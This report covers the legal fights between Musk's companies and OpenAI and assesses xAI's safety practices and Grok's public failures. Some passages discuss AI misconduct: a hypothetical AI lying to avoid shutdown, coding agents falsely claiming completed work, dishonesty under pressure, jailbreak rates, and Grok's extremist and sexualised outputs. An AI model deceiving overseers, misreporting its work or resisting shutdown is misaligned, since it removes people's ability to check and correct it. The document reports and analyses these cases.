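On February 10, 2025, Musk's lawyer delivered an offer of $97.4 billion for all the assets that OpenAI's nonprofit controlled. The bidders were xAI and investors including Valor Equity Partners, Baron Capital, Atreides Management, Vy Capital, 8VC and the investment fund of Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead.

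The offer could hurt OpenAI even if OpenAI refused it. OpenAI was then planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control and to compensate the nonprofit with shares. A charity that gives up something valuable must receive a fair price for it, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object if the price was too low. Control of OpenAI had never been for sale and so had no market price. Without the offer, OpenAI's leaders would have had to rely on estimates, and they had an interest in a low one because shares given to the nonprofit could not go to investors and employees.

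Suppose the business was worth $260 billion, roughly the price investors were discussing that winter. If an appraiser valued the nonprofit's interest at $40 billion, the nonprofit would receive about 15% of the company. If the attorneys general instead treated Musk's $97.4 billion bid as the fair price, it would receive about 37%. The additional $57 billion or so would come out of everyone else's share, even if Musk's group paid nothing.

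The board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the bid an attempt by Musk to disrupt his competition. A charity's directors must serve its purpose and may refuse any price if they think the buyer would serve that purpose worse, whereas directors who have decided to sell an ordinary company must usually seek the highest price. The board could reasonably conclude that handing the technology to a for-profit competitor and its investors would not serve the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that Musk was offering to buy the nonprofit's assets while asking a court to block their transfer to private owners.

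Two days before the board's decision, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board kept the charity's mission and took its assets off the market. By his account, the offer only ensured that the charity would get full value if its leaders insisted on selling. OpenAI took the conditional promise as a sign that he had never seriously meant to buy. The offer is consistent with both readings, since he could have been trying to protect the charity and slow a competitor at the same time.

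OpenAI countersued on April 9, 2025, alleging that the offer was a sham meant to disrupt its reorganisation and its dealings with investors, and part of a longer campaign of harassment. It asked the court to stop Musk from doing anything similar and to make him pay for the damage. A competitor is free to make an unwelcome offer, so the counterclaim depends largely on whether Musk's group had the money and the intention to complete the purchase, and on whether the bid harmed OpenAI. In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaim.

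OpenAI filed the countersuit in Musk's suit over OpenAI's structure. IBTimes Australia wrongly places it in xAI's trade-secret case, which began five months later. In May 2026 the jury decided only claims brought by Musk, and in July the judge appointed a mediator for the claims still open. The court does not appear to have ruled since then on whether the bid was a sham.

In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, under pressure from the two attorneys general, Musk and many other critics. Investors valued the restructured business at about $500 billion that October, so the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth around $130 billion. That was more than Musk's group had offered, though 26% was a smaller share than the 37% in the example above. No one can say how much the bid contributed to this result, but it gave the attorneys general a large figure to compare others with.

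### The trade-secret case

The companies also compete for staff. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession. xAI sued OpenAI that September, accusing it of recruiting them to obtain xAI's secrets. Two of the eight, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly took source code and other confidential material with them, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), a lawyer's analysis of the case.

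Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to try again. The main problem was that xAI had described the conduct of its former employees rather than OpenAI's. Courts in some American states accept that a person who moves to a similar job with a competitor will inevitably use what they know. California rejects that reasoning because it would in effect stop people from changing jobs. A company there is not liable for hiring someone who has a rival's secrets unless the company itself acquires, discloses or uses them.

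xAI's revised complaint came down to one event. Li had allegedly revealed how xAI trained Grok 4 during a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version on June 15, this time for good, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) sets out her two reasons. xAI said that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", from which OpenAI's engineers should have realised that they were hearing xAI's secrets. Lin thought the word could just as well have referred to the confidentiality of the recruitment itself. And even if Li did reveal secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI's people had listened. A company has to do something active to "acquire" a secret. An applicant who volunteers one may be liable for it, but the people interviewing him are not liable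 merely for being in the room.

Lin found that xAI's allegations, even if true, were not enough to hold OpenAI responsible. She did not find that xAI's secrets were safe, or that Li had done nothing wrong. Apple made stronger allegations in a suit it filed against OpenAI on July 10, because they describe people actively taking things. Apple claims that a former engineer kept a company laptop, used a flaw in its login system to get into Apple's files after he had left, and downloaded dozens of confidential documents.

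xAI appealed in July to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That same month OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI should never have brought the claim. Losing is not enough to make a company pay its opponent's lawyers in such a case; OpenAI has to show bad faith. An appeal of this kind usually takes a year or more, so a decision is unlikely before well into 2027.

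xAI's position is also awkward in view of Musk's "free world" defence, at his own trial, of recruiting from OpenAI. He can consistently believe that people should work where they want and still object to the theft of code. But Lin dismissed the case largely because xAI had shown people moving to a competitor and had not shown OpenAI stealing anything.

### The antitrust case

xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI on August 25, 2025, in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Apple had built ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its iPhones. The plaintiffs claim that this arrangement was exclusive and shut out competing chatbots such as Grok. They also accuse Apple of pushing X and rival chatbots down the rankings in its app store, and they want billions of dollars in damages.

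The theory depends on scale, because more users give a chatbot's developer more questions and reactions to learn from and more money to spend on better models. If Apple sends iPhone users' questions only to ChatGPT, OpenAI gets more of both, ChatGPT improves, and competitors fall further behind, however good their models are. For this reason, exclusive deals between the maker of a dominant product and a dominant distributor can break American competition law. Apple called the accusations "speculation on top of speculation" and has long denied that the arrangement was exclusive. iPhone owners can also download the Grok app.

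Apple left the case on September 14, 2026. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that the claims against OpenAI would continue. The companies did not disclose the settlement terms, and asked the court to dismiss the claims against Apple permanently. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the court ruled it irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. OpenAI had a practical reason to ask, because under American antitrust law, companies that take part in an unlawful agreement can each be liable for all the harm it causes, with credit for whatever the others have paid.

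Apple's departure does not show that the accusations were true, because companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. But it leaves OpenAI to defend its arrangement with Apple while Apple is suing it over trade secrets.

On November 17 the judge, Mark Pittman, postponed the trial and all earlier deadlines by 60 days. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), Pittman said the court had no choice but did not explain why. The jury trial is now due to begin on March 15, 2027, and he told the parties to expect it to last no more than three or four days. OpenAI has asked him to decide the case in its favour without a trial, arguing that ChatGPT's place on the iPhone is not exclusive.

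If the case goes to trial, xAI will have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition and that Grok would have done better without it. Musk's admission that xAI needed rebuilding will help OpenAI on the second point, since it suggests another reason people preferred ChatGPT.

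## How xAI handles the risks Musk warns of

### Truth-seeking as a theory of safety

Musk's best-known safety argument for xAI, that a curious AI would spare people because they are interesting, is also his weakest. His argument about lying is better, and he often illustrates it with HAL 9000. As Musk tells the story, HAL had orders to take its crew to an alien monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, and it could obey both orders by delivering the crew dead. He concludes that training an AI to say things it has reason to think false teaches it to deceive, which is dangerous in a powerful system.

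This is a serious argument, because people supervise capable AI systems largely by relying on the systems' own reports. An engineer who gives a coding agent a day's work asks it afterwards what it changed and whether the tests passed. If training has rewarded convenient falsehoods, those answers become worthless just as the work becomes too long to check by hand. An honest AI with a slightly wrong goal would at least disclose the goal when asked, so its developers could try to correct it.

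But an AI that seeks the truth could still lie. If it wanted above all to understand physics, it might correctly predict that people would switch it off if they knew how many computers it meant to take, and that lying to them would prevent this. Its beliefs would be accurate, but, as Bostrom argued, intelligence alone doesn't give a machine human values. Musk must also assume that a mind which understands the world well enough will come to care about people. Some moral philosophers believe something like this about rational agents, but xAI has offered little evidence for it.

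Honesty is the useful part of the idea, and xAI measures it. One of the tests it uses, MASK, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. But xAI sets a very low bar for a company that bases its safety case on truth. In the version of its risk framework dated December 30, 2025, its criterion for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50% (xAI, 2025).

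xAI has since reported much lower rates in its model cards, the documents in which developers publish a model's abilities and test results. It gave 0.67% in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and 1.90% a month later in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). But it had also changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The change is reasonable, though it rules out a direct comparison with the old limit.

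xAI also tested whether coding agents falsely claim to have done work. Grok 4.5 scored 84% for honest reporting, against 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. xAI wrote this test itself, so the comparison with competitors needs some caution. It also reported a bias rate of 20.4% for Grok 4.5 on a test of whether a model favours one side of a contentious issue. xAI left both tests out of the card for Grok 4.6.

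### The risk framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, including thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said a final version would follow within three months. The final version (xAI, 2025) is dated August 20, six months after the draft. xAI replaced it in December and again the following June.

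xAI (2026) covers four risks in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. Two concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and help with cyberattacks. Another is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a persuasive model to cause harm on a large scale. The last is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. xAI took these categories from the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

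For each risk, xAI says it will work out how harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises a full assessment at least once a year and may run smaller ones when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when a new use makes the model riskier. It will continue developing a model, or release it, only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is a strict rule on paper because it covers development as well as release.

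xAI doesn't say what would make a risk unacceptable. It mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures, and it leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". If a model looked too dangerous, xAI could offer some features only to trusted customers, add controls for certain users, or reassess the risk. In an emergency it "may" cut off accounts or temporarily shut a system down. Its firmest promise about incidents is to report them to the authorities when the law requires it.

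Besides the honesty limit, the December framework had one other numerical limit, which required xAI's models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This was not very strict either, because someone who asked 20 different restricted questions could expect about one answer from a model just under the limit. But an outsider with access to the test could have caught xAI breaking this rule, which nobody outside the company can do when a threshold's value is unpublished.

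xAI did respond to new evidence about cyberattacks. In December it said that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional to carry out realistic attacks, so it relied mainly on training them to refuse. By June, xAI accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help and listed filters and monitoring as further safeguards. It also promised protection against distillation, the practice Musk had admitted to in court two months earlier.

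xAI is most tentative about loss of control, the risk Musk has warned about the longest. It calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It plans to train models against deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and to test AI agents in closed environments before release. The uncertainty is real, and competitors struggle with it too. But Musk told a jury that AI might kill everyone, while his company has named no level of capability at which it would stop training a model.

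### What xAI published with its models

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company claimed to have run tests internally. Researchers at competing laboratories were unusually blunt. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities. He may well have been right, but outsiders couldn't check the results until xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on August 20, six weeks after the model.

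xAI has since become faster. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported that release on July 9, 2026, and xAI dated the card July 14. For Grok 4.6, the card has the same date, August 12, as the release reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Five days later xAI revised the card, correcting its results on honesty, self-harm and hacking requests.

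| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100% |
| Harmful or borderline hacking requests answered | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Standard jailbreaks that succeeded | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks that succeeded | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm conversations handled wrongly | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

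(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. StrongREJECT is a public collection of them.)

These failure rates are low, and refusals of weapons questions improved, but several other results got slightly worse. xAI ran most of the safety tests itself and wrote the hacking test, HackerBench. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 35.7% of the harmful or borderline requests on that test. A company that builds both a test and the filters it measures will tend to do well, even without trying to cheat. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that xAI advertised another HackerBench record for Grok 4.7 on September 21.

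The missing thresholds matter most in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4.6 got 67.4% right with its safeguards off. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. SpaceXAI nevertheless concluded that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" and would give a trained person only limited help. That could be true, since growing a dangerous virus takes practical skill that a chatbot can't supply. But the card refers readers to the framework for the thresholds, so nobody outside xAI can tell by how much a model would have to outscore the experts to reach them.

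The cards also cover less than the framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, but xAI reported no such test for Grok 4.6, even though it had by then made manipulation one of its four main risks. xAI published little about loss of control beyond the honesty and sycophancy scores. It may have run other tests without publishing the results.

The Grok 4.6 card describes an experiment relevant to Bostrom's argument that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass people. SpaceXAI asked an earlier version of the model to make its own chat service run faster. In five hours it worked through 297 possible changes and proposed seven. Three went into use, and together they made the service 3.1% faster at reading prompts and 1.5% faster at writing answers. This is ordinary engineering, far from runaway self-improvement. Still, xAI presents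 it only as a strength, says it expects such work to speed up later models, and does not include automated AI research among its four risks.

### Grok's failures on X

Grok's worst public failures, none of which involved weapons, came from the instructions and features that xAI added to the model on X, where it answers users in public.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It did not name the person. In February, the prompt had also been changed to include an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin had blamed that change on an employee who had come from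 OpenAI. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, require a review of changes, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised on July 12. It blamed an update to the software around the model, saying the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Grok's instructions had also told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI removed the faulty code and rewrote the prompt. The repairs promised in May had helped a little by letting outsiders read some of Grok's recent instructions, but the reviews and monitoring had not prevented the failure.

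Grok 4 came out the next day, and users soon noticed that when they asked its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had written. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had looked up its maker's instead. The company changed the prompt. This behavior is awkward for a model that is meant to seek the truth. A few weeks earlier, Musk had publicly called one of Grok's answers about political violence "objectively false" and said he was working on it. He may sometimes be right about such errors, but if he can decide which answers count as errors, what Grok presents as true depends partly on him.

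The episode with the most victims began in late December 2025, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't have the original photographs or the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people without their consent.

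Musk at first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, 2026, X limited the image feature in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but meant that people could still pay to make abusive ones. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after receiving assurances from the company.

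Blocking such edits was an obvious precaution that xAI could have taken before launching the feature. Yet the framework xAI updated on December 30, while users were making these images, would not have required it. In that framework, xAI paid particular attention to catastrophic risk, which California law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. xAI also described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because staff could watch the model in public and respond rapidly. Although these images were public, xAI took about two weeks to stop them.

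### Outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's gift in 2015, now grades AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence collected up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. xAI came seventh, with an F and a score of 0.65 out of 4.3. In the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), it had come fourth of eight, with a D and a score of 1.17.

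| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | B |
| Information sharing | C | D | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D (1.17)** | **F (0.65)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

The fall of three places was less dramatic than it looks, because less than 0.2 points had separated the companies in fourth to eighth place in December. xAI's loss of nearly half its score is more significant. The institute reported finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI or of continuing engagement with existential safety. It also found gaps in the company's tests and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

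These grades involve a lot of judgement. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Five companies answered its questionnaire but xAI did not, so xAI may have lost marks because it had not described some of its practices. The institute also stopped collecting evidence before xAI published its June framework and the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. These documents would answer part of the criticism about testing, but the complaint about thresholds also applies to them.

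Other assessors reached similar conclusions by different methods. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok's mobile app, website and X account. Its *AI Risk Assessment*, dated January 22, 2026, rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and failing content moderation. Microsoft tested Grok 4 before selling access to it, and its customer page, *Grok 4*, warns that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests than other models Microsoft had evaluated and offered through the same service. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, which might make it judge Grok harshly, but it also earns money when customers choose Grok.

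xAI's *Trust & Safety* says that the company actively hires safety researchers and tests its models throughout development. But The Verge reported in February 2026 that one former employee called safety "a dead org" at xAI, and that another said Musk wanted a more "unhinged" model because he associated safety with censorship. Both spoke anonymously after leaving, so they may have had grievances. Still, their account fits the events of July 2025, when xAI encouraged Grok to be less politically correct and dealt with the consequences afterwards.

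xAI's competitors have failed too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding rather than with xAI's grade. No company did better than a D+ for existential safety.

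Anthropic, the highest-ranked company, also had trouble explaining how others used its model. During the American military campaign against Iran in 2026, journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the model, but said the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The leading companies publish more and test more widely than xAI, but their models can still contribute to serious harm.

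### Musk on regulation and slowing down

Musk has supported some rules that would bind his own company. In August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if the models caused catastrophic harm. Musk called his endorsement "a tough call". OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The endorsement is some of the better evidence that Musk's concern is more than a way to attack competitors, because xAI was then building models large enough for the bill to cover.

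He was more selective about the EU's code of practice. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that other parts, especially those on copyright, would damage innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused to sign any of it. Signing the chapter had an effect, since xAI's June 2026 framework closely follows its terms and procedure. xAI may also have given European regulators figures that it left out of the published text.

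xAI has fought state laws on other subjects. In late December 2025 it sued California over a law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, which it said would expose trade secrets and compel speech. At the end of the framework dated December 30, xAI nonetheless added a disclosure under that law. It said Grok had learned from public internet data and from material supplied by third parties, users, contractors and xAI itself, amounting to "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens, the word fragments that models process. This tells outsiders very little. In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring.

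Neither law deals with the risks Musk warns about most, so he can oppose both without contradicting his support for SB 1047. California passed a lighter law on catastrophic risk in 2025, and xAI wrote its December framework to comply with it. But xAI has tried to disclose less than the law requires, even though a company that wants outsiders to trust its safety claims has reasons to disclose more.

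Musk has supported slowing AI development, but xAI has so far given up nothing visible as a result. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies and coordination among competitors and governments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

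Nine days after the essay, xAI released Grok 4.7. Deutscher reported that it had a new base model, which comes from the first and most general phase of training, and that xAI had trained it for longer on harder tasks than its predecessor. xAI must have begun that work before Amodei wrote the essay, so the release doesn't prove that Musk was insincere. But Musk could have used his reply to match Altman's promise, and he still plans to greatly expand computing capacity in 2027.

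On September 29 xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. Companies that sign accept internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A board committee would be a weak check at xAI because Musk can elect most of SpaceX's directors. An auditor could do more if xAI let it see the unpublished thresholds and report whether a model had crossed them.

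## The lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure

### How 26 claims became three

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on February 29, 2024, in a state court in San Francisco. He said they had broken a "founding agreement" to develop AI openly and for the public's benefit. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed and asked the judge to dismiss the case. Musk withdrew the suit in June, a day before the hearing on that request. Since no judge had ruled on his claims, he was free to sue again.

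On August 5, 2024, Musk filed a new suit in the federal court for Northern California. This time he put more weight on deception, alleging that Altman and Brockman had pretended to share his fears about AI to get his money. On November 14 he added xAI and Shivon Zilis as plaintiffs, and Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and others as defendants. By then the suit contained 26 claims, on subjects from charity law to antitrust.

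Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the lawsuit in stages. She dismissed a self-dealing claim because Musk and Zilis had left OpenAI's board and so no longer had the right to bring it. She also dismissed a claim about people serving on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, because they had given up their OpenAI roles months before Musk raised it. In April 2025 she split the rest of the case into two phases, with claims about Musk's donations first and most of the competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims later. That October Musk had to choose between arguing that he had an unwritten contract with OpenAI and arguing unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment.

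The January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* dismissed an unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had never given Microsoft anything. Two fraud claims against OpenAI survived the order but did not reach the jury. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, both against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped them commit the breach. Musk therefore had to prove that his co-founders had misused property they held for a charitable purpose, but no longer had to prove that they had lied to him in 2017.

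### The request to stop the conversion

In November 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would freeze OpenAI's plans until the trial. Courts grant these orders only in unusual cases. The person asking must normally show that he is likely to win, that he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of fairness favours him, and that the order would serve the public.

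The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied Musk's request for an injunction on March 4, 2025. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but noted that no contract or gift document set out any terms, and that Musk himself seemed to have considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chance of winning on the trust claim a "toss-up", which was not enough to justify an injunction.

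If a trust did exist, she thought the other three tests would favour Musk. Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so it would not be unfair to make them wait. The public would benefit from stopping a breach. And she agreed that using tax-subsidised donations to build a for-profit company would do significant and irreparable harm. She offered to hold an early trial on this question in autumn 2025, because the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial began in April 2026.

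The same motion also showed Musk's competitive interest. xAI wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding competitors. It relied mainly on newspaper reports and couldn't produce a statement from any investor. It had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so the judge saw no irreparable harm. Musk's lawyers told her that he had founded xAI, "a public benefit corporation", to carry out his commitment to open-source AI, but xAI had dropped that legal status more than six months before they filed the motion.

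Musk also wanted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the suit as a plaintiff. OpenAI disputed Musk's right to protect charitable assets, but it could not dispute Bonta's. Musk named Bonta as a defendant only because Bonta had not answered a request to join. Bonta declined in April 2025, and his office said it did not see how the suit served the public interest.

The refusal was a setback for Musk, but it did not mean Bonta approved of OpenAI's plans. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, were reviewing them separately, and could get concessions from OpenAI without joining a competitor's lawsuit. In May OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control.

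### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, replacing the capped-profit arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also has the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether this was a good deal for the charity depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would be paid only after investors and employees had received at least $250 billion. If the business pays out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion with caps of $250 billion, but its 26% stake gives it $260 billion. If the business pays out only $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and now gets $65 billion. The nonprofit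 gets the same amount under both arrangements if the total is about $338 billion. Later investors had raised the total of the caps, so the true break-even point was higher.

The nonprofit therefore gave up its claim on profits above the cap in exchange for a more dependable share of ordinary profits. This matters to Musk's argument because the cap was meant for a future in which AI made OpenAI's owners extremely rich. In that future, the restructuring would send most of the extra money to shareholders rather than to the charity.

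The two attorneys general did not object to the restructuring but attached conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. These terms are more specific than anything Musk obtained as a donor, and public officials can enforce them, but they still depend on two boards with nearly the same members.

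Because the change had already taken effect, Musk would have to persuade a judge to undo a transaction that two states had allowed and investors had since relied on.

### Whether the gifts created a trust

Under California law, a charitable trust requires an intention to create it, property, and a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued before trial that Musk could not establish the purpose, and that he had no right to sue in any case.

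Musk had difficulty proving intention because his only evidence was emails. The law helped him somewhat, because California courts prefer to treat a restricted gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift. A conditional gift goes back to the donor, or to someone he has named, if the recipient breaks the condition, but only if the document expressly says so. A trust binds the recipient to use the property for its purpose, and a court can infer one from less formal evidence. Musk had no clause under which OpenAI would forfeit his money, so he was better off arguing that there was a trust.

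The property was the $38 million Musk had donated. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that OpenAI had spent it years before he sued. Spending trust money does not necessarily end the trust, because a court can trace the money to whatever it bought. If a trustee buys a house with trust money, the house belongs to the trust. Musk's lawyers similarly argued that his donations had paid for the technology OpenAI later moved into its company. But money spent on salaries and rent is harder to trace than money spent on a house. Other donors also gave about 71% of OpenAI's donations, and the technology that made OpenAI valuable came largely after investors had replaced donors as its main source of money.

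The law distinguishes between a gift to a charity for its general use and a gift for a specific purpose. For example, a donation to a university hospital creates a trust if the donor gives it for medical research, but not if the donor gives no instructions. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for general use because he had asked for nothing beyond what its founding documents already promised.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument. She reasoned that a gift for medical research creates a trust even at a hospital that already does medical research, so Musk's terms could create one even though OpenAI was already open-source and nonprofit when he gave. This reasoning is generous to donors, but they must still prove that they set the terms. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had set them.

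### Whether a donor could sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, partly because attorneys general cannot watch every charity. The court still wanted to exclude members of the public who might harass charities with lawsuits. A donor is not a trustee but has a closer connection to the charity than the general public does, so it remained unclear how far the ruling helped someone like Musk.

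The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law that does not bind courts, said that a donor could not sue merely because he had created the trust, but the 2012 edition says he can. OpenAI objected that California courts had never adopted this change. Gonzalez Rogers replied that those courts regularly followed the newer edition, and that a state appeal court had already allowed a donor to sue in the 2005 case about a professorship in heart surgery. That donor, though, had a written contract with the university.

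OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his rights by donating through intermediaries. It relied on a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision in the case of Philip Pinkert, who had paid into a donor-advised fund at Charles Schwab and sued over its fees. Pinkert lost because he had no right to decide where the money for fees went. OpenAI reasoned that Musk, too, no longer owned what he had paid into his funds.

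The judge thought it mattered that Pinkert had complained about the fund, while Musk complained about the charity that received the money. Musk had kept the right to recommend where his money went, and the funds had followed his recommendation to give it to OpenAI. The judge wrote that a large number of charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce if donors lost their standing whenever they used an intermediary.

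Her reasoning makes practical sense, because a charity's promises to a donor shouldn't become worthless when he pays through Fidelity. Its legal basis is less certain, because the Ninth Circuit left open in Pinkert's case what kind of right a donor to such a fund keeps. That court could disagree with her if Musk's case reaches it.

### The case each side put to the jury

Musk testified first, from April 28 to 30, 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said, "You can't steal a charity." Molo compared OpenAI's company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. His best evidence for this was the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's staff and technology, along with the passages in Brockman's journal.

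Musk also tried to show that Altman had interests of his own. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Musk's side said that Altman owned more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy and the chip maker Cerebras. Both had signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers also spent hours on the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 and Microsoft's part in his return. This evidence was relevant to whether Altman had served the charity faithfully, but most of it concerned events long after Musk's last gift and did little to establish the gifts' terms.

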